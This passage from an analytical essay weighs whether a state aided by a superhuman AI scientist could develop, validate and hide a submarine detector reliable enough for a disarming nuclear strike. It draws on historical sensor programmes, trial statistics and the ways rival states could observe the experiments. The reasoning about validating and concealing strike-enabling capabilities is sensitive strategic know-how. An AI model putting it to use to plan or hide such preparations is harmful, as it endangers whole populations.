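The team also mapped the area twice. The two maps had a correlation of 99.8 per cent and typically differed by 1.149 nT, which implies that the magnetic features in the area varied by roughly 18 nT. The high correlation therefore mostly reflects strong, fixed features that appear in both maps. A navy could subtract the seabed's mapped field from later readings to look for changes, but the assumed hull at one kilometre would change the reading by only about a hundredth of the typical difference between the two maps.

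The Star, citing earlier studies, writes that a sensor this good could pinpoint a submarine and even detect the waves behind it. The abstract of the primary paper describes a mapping system and doesn't mention submarines. Military interest is still plausible, because the paper by Xu, Wang and colleagues cites work on finding underwater targets from the air. The Star also notes that the published trials include no tests in extreme conditions. BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* covers the same sensor and, despite its headline, concludes that submarines are unlikely to become obsolete.

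Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026) reports that a drone carrying a magnetometer from QuantX Labs, an Australian company, detected a shipwreck while flying along the South Australian coast. The Australian government paid for the project. The team knew where the wreck was, so it could check the detection. But the article does not give the wreck's depth, the drone's height, the signal strength or the number of false alarms. Unlike a submarine, the wreck also stays in one place and has not been demagnetised to make it harder to find.

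Another Australian company, Q-CTRL, tested a gravity sensor on a vessel in the Coral Sea (Hill, August 2026, *Q-CTRL navigate vessel in Coral Sea using quantum sensing*). The system measured small variations in gravity along the vessel's route and compared them with existing maps. The company says it found the vessel's position to within one nautical mile (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Q-CTRL demonstrates GPS-free maritime navigation using quantum gravity sensing*). The sensor stood in a passenger cabin without temperature control, motion stabilisation or periodic recalibration, and software corrected for the movement. The engineering is impressive, but the sensor was detecting the seabed's geology, which is enormous and doesn't move.

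The press has linked a Chinese gravity sensor directly to submarines. Army Recognition's *China works on quantum gravity sensor to detect US nuclear submarines* traces the story to a South China Morning Post report of 3 April 2026 about work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The superconducting device is about the size of an office cubicle and has worked outside the laboratory. El Español's *China trabaja en un sensor cuántico que utiliza la gravedad*, which names no scientific paper, argues that an 18,000-tonne American submarine still exerts a gravitational pull even when it hides its sound.

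This argument does not account for buoyancy. A submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, or it would rise or sink, so its gravitational pull is nearly the same as that water's. The small remaining difference comes from the uneven distribution of the submarine's weight. Without the cancellation, a mass of 18,000 tonnes would accelerate a sensor 500 metres away by about 5 × 10⁻⁹ m/s². If the submarine's centre of gravity is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, the difference at that distance directly above it is only about 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Uneven weight along the hull might add about as much again.

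*Testing gravitational physics with superconducting gravimeters* (2009) reports roughly that sensitivity, 10⁻¹¹, for an instrument measuring for a year at a quiet site on land. A ship in a moderate sea rises and falls with accelerations around a hundred billion times larger. Subtracting the readings of two gravity sensors in one frame can cancel most of that movement, but *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015) explains that this also removes much of the gravity signal, so the instruments' own noise limits what they can detect. El Español acknowledges that the Chinese sensor is not yet sensitive enough to find submarines at long range.

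### Cobra Mist

An instrument can also pass its equipment tests but fail in use. In the late 1960s the US Air Force built Cobra Mist, a radar at Orford Ness on the English coast, to monitor aircraft and missiles in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It bounced radio waves off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, to detect targets up to 2,000 nautical miles away. In *The Enigma of the AN/FPS-95 OTH Radar*, Fowle, Key and colleagues describe what went wrong, drawing on their experience of the project.

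The ground returns a far stronger echo than an aircraft, about 35 million times stronger in one example. The radar was supposed to separate the two by the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object gives to its echo. To detect aircraft reliably, it had to suppress the ground echo by 85 to 90 decibels, a factor of 300 million to a billion. In operation it achieved only 60 to 70 decibels, a factor of one to ten million. A mysterious noise appeared at the same distances as the ground echo and hid the aircraft. Even when the operators knew an aircraft's flight plan, they tracked it less than half the time.

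The engineers based their estimate of Cobra Mist's performance mainly on Madre, an earlier radar on Chesapeake Bay. But Madre usually scanned the sea, whereas Cobra Mist scanned land. The engineers also relied on a computer program written for radio communication, which nobody had shown to work for this kind of radar.

Fowle and colleagues list 20 equipment tests for finding the cause. In many of them, the engineers fed a very clean signal into some part of the system and looked for added noise. They transmitted from the sea wall, from a helicopter half a mile away and from an aircraft circling four miles out. After repairs to the antenna, the equipment added far too little noise to explain the problem. But the artificial signals had the same strength from pulse to pulse, while real ground echoes varied, so the tests might have missed a fault in the converter that turned the signal into numbers.

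The engineers then looked for a cause outside the radar. The Naval Research Laboratory investigated whether echoes from meteors were partly responsible for the noise. In an experiment that compared land with sea, the noise came mostly with echoes from land, although echoes from the sea were about as strong. This suggested a cause other than meteors, but Fowle and colleagues thought the evidence too limited to be conclusive. They also calculated that the Soviet Union could have produced the noise with a chain of small repeaters, each transmitting a few watts. No test at the site could show whether it had.

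The Air Force closed the radar on 30 June 1973, after spending between $100 million and $150 million. IRGON's *COBRA MIST* reports that a rejected bidder had studied the specification and judged the design flawed, and that British minutes attributed more of the poor performance to the data processing and displays. A superhuman scientist might have agreed with the bidder before construction began, and would probably also have thought of the missing tests. But some of those tests needed a working radar pointed at the real landscape, and the Air Force learned there was a mystery only after it had built the radar. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* credits the impressive performance of Australia's later JORN radar to 50 years of better technology and hard-won experience.

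### How LIGO earned trust

Proponents of a secret submarine detector can point to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, as a more encouraging case. In September 2015 it detected a collision of two black holes. Nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave before, so LIGO's scientists could not practise on a known source, but they still persuaded other physicists that the detection was real.

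LIGO's scientists first calibrated the detector by pushing on its mirrors with a separate laser of known force, which showed them how the output responded to a known movement. They used similar methods to inject artificial signals, moving the mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would. A team hunting submarines could do much the same by towing a loop of cable behind a boat. A ten-metre square loop with ten turns and a current of 100 amperes has the magnetic moment assumed for the hull. This would test how the sensor responds to a magnet of that strength, but not whether the target state's submarine has that magnetic moment. The searching state would partly have to guess the hull's field, whereas LIGO's scientists could compute the expected wave from general relativity.

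LIGO rules out local disturbances, such as a passing lorry, by checking that its two detectors, about 3,000 kilometres apart, register the same signal within ten milliseconds of each other. Magnetic sensors that far apart could not detect the same submarine. Two drones a few hundred metres apart could, but they would also detect the same swell, rock and wreck. A better check might be to look for two different effects, such as the hull's magnetism and its wake on the surface, because fewer things imitate both.

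The separation also let LIGO's scientists measure the false alarm rate. They shifted one detector's record in time relative to the other's by more than a wave's travel time between them, so any remaining matches had to be chance. By repeating this with many different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of more than 600,000 years of background. No chance match was as strong as the real event, and they concluded that noise would produce a match that strong less than once in about 200,000 years.

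This method would work poorly for detecting submarines. Most false alarms at sea would probably come from real objects that both sensors detected. Shifting the records also breaks up matches that have a shared cause, so the calculation would leave these false alarms out and give a rate that was far too low.

The blind injection of 2010 would transfer much better. That September, a few people secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. The rest of the collaboration found the signal, estimated that noise would produce one like it less than once in 7,000 years, and spent months preparing a paper before learning in March 2011 that the signal was artificial. The exercise tested the people as well as the instrument. A navy could add artificial submarines to its data in the same way, without telling the analysts whether or when it had. It would learn how often the analysts found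 the kind of signal it had imagined.

LIGO also had an easier standard to meet. It needed to show that one event was real, and could miss many others. Black holes, unlike submarines, do not change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2017, telescopes also provided independent confirmation when they saw the light from a neutron-star collision that the gravitational-wave detectors had recorded. An attacker could tolerate very few missed submarines and would need confirmation before attacking.

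### What AI and robots could speed up

The superhuman scientist would save the most time on design and software. AI has already proposed better detector layouts, and Q-CTRL's trial suggests good software can replace some of the heavy machinery that used to keep sensors still. Human engineers are also moving fairly quickly. *Precision Magnetometers for Aerospace Applications* (2021) reported that the best magnetometers light enough for typical drones were several orders of magnitude less sensitive than superconducting ones, and listed miniature atomic magnetometers as a possible alternative. Within about five years, the Chinese team and QuantX had both flown atomic sensors from drones.

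People or robots would still have to build the instrument and take it to the site. QuantX expanded its manufacturing team to produce its own rubidium cells, the small glass containers of vapour central to its sensor, and says that this shortened development. In *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025), a Chinese team credits different members with the electronics, optics, temperature control, vacuum chambers, field survey, site modelling and data processing. An AI could do the last two tasks inside a data centre and design most of the rest.

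Part of this work could be done in automated laboratories, where software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines what the software tries next. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the results argued that the laboratory had misread many of its measurements and found no new materials. A superhuman scientist would presumably interpret the measurements better. The robots do seem to work quickly, and they could help a state develop a new superconductor or vapour cell without going to sea.

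The time AI could save depends on how much of the work is design and analysis. Suppose a sensor needs ten rounds of development, each with a month of design and analysis, a month of building and a month of measurement. If AI reduced the design and analysis to almost nothing, the programme would shrink from 30 months to about 20. If better designs also halved the number of rounds, it would take about ten months. Robots could also shorten the building, especially if they made many versions at once.

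Slower noise takes longer to measure. A disturbance at 0.01 hertz takes 100 seconds per cycle, and estimating its power to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 cycles, or nearly three hours. That is a short delay in a laboratory, but over the sea the team would need such measurements in many kinds of swell and weather, and at different heights and speeds. It could fly several sensors at once and work in both hemispheres to sample winter and summer together, so it might not have to wait a full year. But every extra aircraft could leave an observable trace, and a noise like Cobra Mist's might still appear only when the complete system was operating in its intended location.

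## Trials against real submarines, and how many are enough

Once the complete system works over the right sea, the searching state has to test it on a submarine at a known position. It can send one of its own boats past the sensor at a set depth and speed as often as it likes, but it cannot control the target state's boats, which differ from its own in size, machinery, hull coating, magnetic treatment and patrol habits.

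A weaker hull field shortens the range of an aircraft's magnetic sensor, just as more noise in the sensor does. If the target state demagnetises its boats ten times better than the searching state demagnetises its own, the sensor will detect them at only 40 per cent of the range in the trials.

An effect that nobody else has thought of may vary less from boat to boat, because no navy has tried to suppress it. Any differences would then come mostly from the hull's size and shape, which photographs taken in port partly reveal. A new method has this advantage only if the target state has not also discovered the effect.

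### HMS Scotsman and other stand-ins

In the 1950s, British scientists had to choose stand-ins for Soviet submarines they knew little about. *Really Ancient History* (Rule, 2013) describes their attempt to hear submarines 100 miles away by comparing the sounds reaching widely spaced hydrophones on the sea floor. In 1954, off Cornwall, they detected a submarine at 70 miles while it was snorting (running its diesel engines just below the surface with a breathing tube raised). They also made a first test against HMS *Scotsman*, a submarine the navy had silenced.

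The scientists then laid a larger array off Unst, the northernmost of the Shetland Islands. Between September 1956 and February 1957 they held three trials there of about nine days each. The *Scotsman* and three other British submarines were among the targets. The scientists had hoped for a range of hundreds of miles but got about 50, and fishing boats caused far more interference than they had expected. A fourth trial, with an array farther out to sea, reached 70 miles.

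By then Britain was building the *Porpoise* class, which radiated only about 3 per cent as much noise power while snorting as earlier submarines did. The system's range against such boats would fall to a few tens of miles at best. The scientists concluded that it would be ineffective against the new, quieter submarines, and most moved to other work.

They did not know that Soviet submarines were much noisier than the *Porpoise* class. Rule, who worked in US naval intelligence, had heard of a report that the array detected a Soviet nuclear submarine at long range, but he never received any data from Unst. Britain may have given up on a system that worked against Soviet submarines because the submarines it used in trials were too quiet. Testing against quiet submarines was still a sensible precaution, since Soviet engineers could be expected to make theirs quieter. For an attacker, testing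 against submarines that are too easy to find is much more dangerous, because the attacker discovers the mistake only when a surviving submarine fires.

Good stand-ins are scarce even for testing ordinary weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, could not assess how well a destroyer's sonar system would perform against midget and coastal diesel submarines, because the US Navy had no stand-ins that accurately represented them. In tests of a lightweight torpedo, DOT&E found that a stand-in had portrayed the threat in a way that could have biased the results, so the Navy needed to repeat some of the tests. For the Navy's heavyweight torpedo, DOT&E wrote in fiscal year 2024 that whether future testing would be adequate depended on having representative stand-ins.

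### What the US Navy tests on its own boats

The US Navy has spent more than 50 years looking for ways to detect its own missile submarines, so that it can develop countermeasures before an enemy uses those methods. McHugh, who once managed this research under the SSBN Security Program, traces the program to a task force in the late 1960s that tried to work out how safe the submarines were. The task force couldn't give a definite answer because too little was known about the threat and the physics. According to HigherGov's *SSBN Security Technology Program*, the Navy requested $63.3 million for the research in fiscal year 2026, about twice what it spent in 2014, without adjusting for inflation.

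The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University leads the technical work. Holmboe and Seymour explain in *APL's Submarine Security Program* that the laboratory set out to learn what the laws of physics permit, regardless of what Soviet forces appeared to be doing. They quote an admiral who oversaw the programme in the 1970s: "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat."

Ravnus, who helped set up the programme, describes a process much like the one that turns a candidate effect into a trusted detector, except that it leads to countermeasures instead of an attack. The researchers do not consider their investigation of a promising technology complete until they have demonstrated the technology at full scale at sea. Some lines of research took ten years or more and several major experiments.

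Many of these experiments used the Navy's own submarines. Researchers measured the electric and magnetic fields of fully submerged boats. They had submarines release dye to see whether a pursuer could follow the wake. They built models of the wake from theory, towing tanks and full-scale experiments, and validated the models with more measurements at sea.

A submarine that stands in for the real target in trials may differ from it in a way that affects detection. Moser's flights in the 1950s and 1960s occasionally recorded infrared marks above submerged submarines. The security programme later traced such marks, which it called scars, to swirling water shed by the sail planes, the horizontal fins on the tower of many American submarines. British missile submarines carry their forward planes on the hull, so they might leave a weaker mark or none. A detector that worked every time in American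 trials could therefore fail against the British submarines, for a reason nobody knew until researchers had explained the marks.

The Navy also studies how its crews behave. McHugh describes an electronic log that records sonar, engineering and other data throughout every patrol. Ravnus mentions exercises in forward areas, held at random and "in statistically significant numbers", to confirm that submarines on patrol were secure. Random timing helps because a crew may behave differently if it knows when a test is coming. A searching state could collect similar evidence about its own crews, but it would have to infer the habits of the target state's crews from outside.

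### Counting successes

If a detector finds a submarine with probability p, and the trials are independent, it will succeed n times in a row with probability pⁿ. A detector with a 90 per cent chance per trial would succeed 29 times in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A navy that sees 29 straight successes can therefore claim a detection probability of at least 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The general formula is

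n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

This is far from enough for an attack on ten boats. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten, the attacker needs a chance p of about 99.5 per cent of finding each one (p¹⁰ = 0.95). Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes 585 straight successes, or about 925 trials in total if there is one miss.

The detector also has to be better than the figure it is meant to prove. One that finds 99.5 per cent of submarines has only a 5 per cent chance of completing all 585 trials without a miss. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would need to find about 99.96 per cent.

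DOT&E reports that the Navy collected data from 115 exercise firings of an upgraded torpedo between November 2019 and September 2020. At that pace, 585 trials would take nearly five years. Detection trials can go faster because they don't require firing anything. If satellites carry the sensor over each of ten of the navy's own patrolling boats once a day, it will get 600 looks in two months, and the navy can check the results against the boats' logs.

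The sheer number of trials may therefore be the easy part. Sixty looks at one boat, on one patrol, with one crew, are not 60 independent trials. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the total number of looks, m is the number of looks at each boat, and ρ is the correlation between looks at the same boat. With 60 looks at each of ten boats and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 looks are worth only about 20 independent trials. That is fewer than the 29 needed to show a detection probability of 90 per cent. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 87.

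Repeated looks also help the attacker. If each look has an 83 per cent chance of finding a boat, and the looks are independent, three looks will find it at least once about 99.5 per cent of the time. Showing an 83 per cent chance takes only 17 straight successes instead of 585. But whatever hides a submarine from the first look, such as its depth or the layering of the water, will probably still be there for the second. The attacker would have to test how closely the looks are related before relying on the smaller number of trials. It would also have to finish all three looks before the boat had moved far.

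### One cause, ten escapes

A shared cause can also make every boat undetectable at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the target state has a countermeasure, or that its boats have some feature, that defeats the detector completely. If c is this chance, the probability of finding all ten boats is

(1 − c) × p¹⁰

Even with a perfect p, the attacker has at most a 90 per cent chance of success. A million successful trials against its own boats would not raise that limit if none of those boats has the countermeasure.

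The searching state can't simply fit the countermeasure to its own submarine, because it may not know the countermeasure exists. Ravnus says that the countermeasures the United States developed and deployed remain classified. Navy Times reports that the US Navy is still looking for new prototype technologies to reduce many kinds of signal, including chemical, optical, radiological and hydrodynamic ones. A target state could also weaken an effect by accident, for example by changing a propeller to make it quieter.

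Random trials are much better at exposing a shared weakness that comes from ocean conditions. Suppose the detector always fails in one kind of water, which covers 1 per cent of the patrol area. If the navy picks the places for its 585 trials at random, it has a 99.7 per cent chance of testing in that water at least once. If it holds every trial near home, it may never test there. *System-Level Testing in Operational Environments* warns that without enough control over a system's variables, it can be impossible to estimate the system's performance in combat from tests.

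### Counting false alarms in an empty sea

False alarms are much easier to measure, because nearly all of the sea has no submarine in it. Suppose the search area is 10 million square kilometres and the detector makes one decision per square kilometre per day. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the detector raises ten a day. After ten days it will have raised about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent if the alarms are independent. This can be done with ordinary recordings, without a submarine taking part.

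However, the recordings may include a few submarines. If ten boats are in the area and the detector finds them all, it will raise 20 alarms a day, and the operators may not know which ten are real. Counting all 20 as false would give two per million, twice the true rate. This error is safe because it makes the detector look worse than it is. The operators could reduce it by recording in waters that submarines avoid, although the natural background there might be different.

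The average rate can also be misleading, because a storm or a season of strong internal waves might produce hundreds of false alarms in one region and hardly any elsewhere. A year of recordings would cover each ordinary season at least once, without any staged encounters.

An attacker might tolerate ten false alarms a day. It could strike all 20 places, if it had enough warheads and the positions were recent, or it could look again the next day. By then a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres. With 20 alarms spread at random over the search area, a circle of that size would contain 0.31 alarms on average. The next day, nearly three quarters of the false alarms would therefore have no new alarm within that circle, and the operators could discard them. A real submarine would usually appear again. Searching more often would remove false alarms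 faster, because the submarine would have less time to move.

### Different seas and seasons

A trial at sea isn't easy even when the submarine cooperates. Project Artemis, a US Navy experiment that ran from the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, aimed to detect a submerged submarine at 500 nautical miles by sending out powerful low-frequency sound and listening for the echo. A converted tanker lowered the sound source, a wall of 1,440 transducers, to about 1,000 metres. Between 1961 and 1963, cable ships laid the receivers off Bermuda, on 210 masts along the slope of an underwater mountain.

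The transducers passed their tests individually but interfered with each other when engineers put them together. Weaker ones absorbed power from their neighbours and failed, and the engineers never completely solved the problem. For the final test, the Navy placed a submarine with a transponder at about the planned range. The transponder answered the sound with a reference signal, but the system still failed. The tanker had trouble holding its position, some of the receivers had deteriorated, and scientists did not understand well enough how sound scatters in the ocean.

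A superhuman scientist could probably have designed better transducers for Artemis, and modern computers would have removed the project's main technical limit, slow signal processing. But Artemis suffered from both mechanical failures and gaps in knowledge of ocean physics, which are hard to separate with a single failed test. The researchers needed more measurements to learn how much of the problem came from the ocean.

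The Navy's Long Range Acoustic Propagation Program took such measurements for about 25 years. Solomon (2011), in *Memoir of the Long Range Acoustic Propagation Program (LRAPP)*, counts roughly 96 exercises, from the Caribbean and the Mediterranean to the North Pole. Each took about 18 months from conception to the end of work at sea. One exercise in 1973 covered about a quarter of the Pacific, and many of its ships never saw each other.

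The researchers kept going back to sea because measurements from one place and time could not simply be applied to another. But they could use the measurements to check a computer model, then use the model to make predictions for other waters. Before an exercise, the modelers had to predict every planned measurement and seal the predictions in a jar. Afterwards they opened the jar in front of their colleagues and had to explain any large differences between the predictions and the measurements. Solomon, who developed some of the models, recalls that the modelers did not enjoy this but that it made them improve their work.

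A two-week exercise in the eastern Atlantic settled a dispute over a planned extension of the Navy's sea-floor listening network. Some engineers thought the background noise there was too loud for the extension. The programme's scientists believed the noise came mostly from certain directions, so a directional array could listen between the ships. They measured a difference of 10 to 15 decibels between directions, a factor of 10 to 30. The Navy then spent about $180 million on the extension, and according to Solomon it worked just as predicted.

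This exercise also suggests that AI could save time by greatly shortening the planning and analysis. If the exercise took the usual 18 months, the two weeks at sea were only about 3 per cent of the total.

In the early 1980s, Soviet missile submarines stopped patrolling off the American coast and stayed in waters near their bases. This made much of the earlier evidence less useful, because the US Navy now needed to know how sound travels near and under the Arctic ice. It lacked measurements from almost everywhere in the Arctic, and the programme's exercises there continued into the 1990s.

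An attacker that can choose when to strike might not need to test its detector in bad weather. A detector that works only in calm weather could be enough for a surprise attack, provided the weather is calm above every boat at once. If each of ten boats has calm weather 80 per cent of the time, independently, all ten have it on about one day in nine. At 30 per cent, that would happen about once in 460 years. Boats that patrol close together share the same weather, which makes a suitable day much more likely.

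### Would a president believe it?

After all these trials, a political leader would still have to decide whether to act. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state can't be completely certain where a rival's weapons are unless it is completely certain that it has seen through every countermeasure, and that it can't test a disarming strike in advance. Winter-Levy added that the strike would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief that it would succeed. He said leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but are much less sure what losing an AI race would mean.

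Their argument is strongest for the strike as a whole. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at nearly the same moment, perhaps while disrupting communications, and it cannot practise that on the real target. It could partly rehearse finding the submarines by locating them day after day without attacking, although it would still have to check whether the positions were right.

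*Replacing trials with theory.* The figure of 585 assumes that nobody knows anything about the detector beforehand. Suppose well-tested theory gives a 90 per cent chance that the detector works as designed and finds 99.9 per cent of boats, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw and finds only 90 per cent. The chance of finding all ten boats is then about 93 per cent before any trial. Five successful trials in a row raise it to 95 per cent, because a flawed detector is less likely to achieve them.

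This is a strong reply, and a superhuman scientist would presumably be good at supplying the theory. But if the flaw appears only with the target state's boats and hides all of them, successes against the searching state's own boats are equally likely with or without it, so the chance of finding all ten stays at about 89 per cent however many trials there are. The president would also have to trust the 90 per cent figure itself, which might come from the same AI that designed the detector. Admirals did act on predictions from the acoustic programme, but a mistake would have cost them $180 million, whereas the president could lose several cities.

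*Tracking real patrols.* Trials against the target state's own submarines would address this flaw directly, and navies have sometimes been able to follow foreign submarines. Solomon reports that two old minesweepers towing hydrophones had more than 671 hours of verifiable contact with Soviet submarines over three months in the Mediterranean in 1972. If each contact lasted ten hours on average, that was about 67 encounters. An aircraft with a new sensor could have flown over during any of them and measured a known target.

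These encounters would be a biased sample, however, because they include only submarines that the navy could already hear. They would leave out the quietest boats, which the new detector is most needed to find. The navy can also run out of encounters. Solomon writes that the Soviet submarines left the Mediterranean for a long time once they realised they were in danger of being detected. Winter-Levy agrees that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

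The searching state could get a less biased sample from the boats' returns to port. It could have the AI track every boat from departure and seal its predictions, as the acoustic modelers did. Satellite photographs would later show whether each boat returned when and where its predicted track ended. This would test the detector on the target state's own submarines and crews, with any countermeasures they use in peacetime. It would not test countermeasures reserved for a crisis, and a correctly predicted arrival would be weak evidence that the AI had known the boat's exact position in mid-ocean.

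It would also be slow. If ten boats are at sea and each patrol lasts 75 days, about 49 patrols end each year. Collecting 29 straight successes would take about seven months, and 585 would take 12 years. Following a boat for a whole patrol is a harder test than finding it once, so fewer successes might be convincing. A state that already had a good theory might be satisfied after a year or two.

A leader who expected to lose a war anyway might accept less than a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten boats. An even chance requires a detection probability of about 93.3 per cent per boat, which takes 44 straight successes to show. An attacker with missile defences, for example, might tolerate one surviving boat. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least nine requires about 96.3 per cent per boat, which takes 80 straight successes to show.

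Winter-Levy describes a disagreement about whether such partial success is worth anything. Many academics think it hardly matters, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The second view makes an imperfect detector much more useful, particularly for making threats, and makes the number of trials partly a political choice. But the smaller numbers are still valid only if boats escape independently. If they all escaped for the same reason, all ten would survive.

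McHugh notes that as the American missile submarine fleet shrinks from 41 boats to 14, each boat matters more. The attacker's task is easier still when a country has only one boat at sea, as Britain often does, and Britain has no other nuclear weapons. To show a 95 per cent chance of finding that boat, an attacker would need 59 straight successes, about a tenth of the number needed for ten boats.

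A smaller fleet also gives the attacker fewer chances to practise on the real target. With one boat at sea and 75-day patrols, about five patrols end each year, so 59 successes would again take about 12 years. The attacker could finish sooner by testing on its own submarines, but it would again have to guess how closely they resemble the target.

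## What another state could see of the experiments

A searching state that runs dozens or hundreds of trials gives other states many chances to notice them. The target state might learn that an experiment took place, that it concerned submarine detection, or that it worked, and each of these requires different evidence.

If a ship stays in one spot for a week, or an aircraft flies back and forth in parallel lines, the target state can tell that some experiment is under way. It can rarely tell why, because an oceanographer or a geologist might need the same ship, aircraft and instruments. To learn the purpose, it needs evidence that connects the instrument with submarines, such as a stolen document or information from an engineer. It can't tell whether the experiment worked unless it gets the results or sees later behaviour that would make little sense without good results, such as an order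 for 50 more sensors.

### Knowing the purpose but not the result

American analysts in the 1980s knew a lot about the purpose of Soviet research on submarine detection but very little about its success. *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs* (Babcock, 1986) reported that they had identified 13 Soviet institutes working on the problem. They had also learned from public and secret sources that some of the researchers had previously done experiments on laser weapons. But a 60-person CIA group could not determine whether radar in orbit could find a submerged submarine from small changes on the sea surface, and concluded that the science was too uncertain to rule it out.

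More detail about the experiments did not help much in judging their importance. *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, an American assessment with 280 references, found that Soviet scientists had been running radar experiments at sea for several years longer than American scientists had, and on a similar scale, but it left open how much this mattered. A reader who thought radar could do almost nothing against submerged submarines could still conclude that the Soviet effort was harmless.

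Even a photograph of a sensor may not show whether it works. Soviet attack submarines carried a wake sensor called SOKS, a set of spikes and cups on external fins. Outsiders could not assess it realistically without knowing how, or whether, it worked (GeoGarage, 2017).

A target state can respond without this knowledge. Congress ordered a $10 million CIA study, and a Pentagon official told Babcock that the Navy had built countermeasures against non-acoustic detection into its planned Seawolf attack submarine. The searching state therefore has good reason to hide the purpose of its experiments as well as their results. If it has found an effect that nobody else has thought of, it also has to hide which effect it is measuring, because a target state that knows only that somebody is working on submarine detection doesn't know which effect to suppress.

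The evidence also has to convince people who may have reasons to doubt it. Some Navy officials thought rival services were exaggerating the Soviet threat to get more funding. One admiral told Congress that "the ocean turns transparent every year at budget time".

### Computers, laboratories and staff

Computing leaves few outward signs that it concerns submarines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and that infrared images may show the steady temperature of one in use. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from other kinds, and even less likely to show whether its chips are simulating submarine wakes or answering customers' questions.

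AI research poses a similar detection problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, which Scher considers too little to detect reliably. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips, which makes the work easier to notice. Sensor research has the same pattern, except that the large experiments need ships and aircraft.

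Another state may learn much more by breaking into a data centre than by watching it with satellites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions an attack in which somebody stole intellectual property from a large American technology company's AI data centre. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the leading state cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 people and can combine hacking with recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware over several years. If they copied the superhuman scientist's files, they could learn the purpose, effect and results of every experiment at once. The searching state could disconnect the data centre from outside networks, but people would then have to carry in the data from each trial.

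A laboratory that builds magnetic sensors emits almost nothing that anyone could measure from the street. Another state could learn more from its purchases, especially if the laboratory needs an export licence for lasers or superconducting parts. But atomic clocks, medical scanners and quantum computers use many of the same components. Satellites can photograph the long building that a towing tank needs, but they can't see the model in the water under the roof.

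Scientists have often been easier to track than their equipment. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could find secret AI projects by looking for researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, front companies and unexplained new buildings.

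A superhuman scientist would weaken this kind of evidence. The state's human physicists could stay in their jobs and keep publishing while the AI did the secret work. Fewer people would also know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in five years is then about 63 per cent with 200 people and about 10 per cent with 20.

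### Aircraft, satellites, cables and submarines

Other states can often track an aircraft by radar or from its radio signals, but they can't tell from this what it carries. Many patrol aircraft already have a magnetic sensor in the tail, so a new one in the same housing would look no different. A drone that tows a sensor on a long cable is more conspicuous. States usually warn ships and pilots to stay away before firing missiles or torpedoes. A sensor that only measures endangers nobody, so its trials don't need a closed area of sea, which would attract attention.

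A state can't hide a satellite launch, and other states and amateurs will track the satellite afterwards. But the state can easily give the satellite a civilian purpose, because scientists and weather forecasters also want measurements of the sea. If the new method is a better way to analyse images from existing satellites, other states will see nothing new in orbit.

Sea-floor arrays are harder to disguise while ships are laying them. A cable ship moves slowly, may stay in an area for weeks, and leaves behind equipment that another state's submarine could inspect. But telephone companies and scientific observatories lay cables too. A state that listened through an existing fibre-optic cable would need only a new instrument on shore.

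To run a trial with its own submarine, the searching state has to send the boat to sea. Satellites can photograph it leaving port, but after it dives they can't show whether it is on patrol, training a crew or acting as a target. Support ships or repeated short trips might suggest a trial, and dye in the water would suggest one more strongly.

### Sensors that emit and sensors that don't

A passive sensor measures heat, sound, magnetism or reflected sunlight that is already there. It sends out no signal that another state could intercept, although the aircraft carrying it may use radar and radio. An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what returns, so anyone with a suitable receiver may detect the signal.

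The difference is greatest for sonar. Suppose a ship sends out a pulse that spreads evenly in all directions and reaches a submarine at a distance r. If the submarine scatters the sound like an object with an effective area A, the echo that returns to the ship is weaker than the pulse at the submarine by a factor of

A / (4πr²)

For a submarine with an effective reflecting area of 1,000 square metres at a distance of 100 kilometres, the echo that reaches the ship is about 125 million times weaker than the sound that reaches the submarine. Layers in the real ocean channel the sound and narrow this gap, but the submarine still receives a far stronger signal, so its crew will usually detect the sonar long before the sonar operators detect the submarine.

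Radar has the same weakness in principle, because ships, aircraft and satellites can record its pulses. But civilian satellites already scan the ocean with radar, so the pulses alone don't reveal what their owner is looking for. A laser beam is narrow, so few people outside it would notice it. Blue-green light travels farthest through seawater, so a blue-green laser over deep water might suggest a search for submarines, though over shallow water it could be mapping the seabed.

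### One trial that is easy to hide and one that isn't

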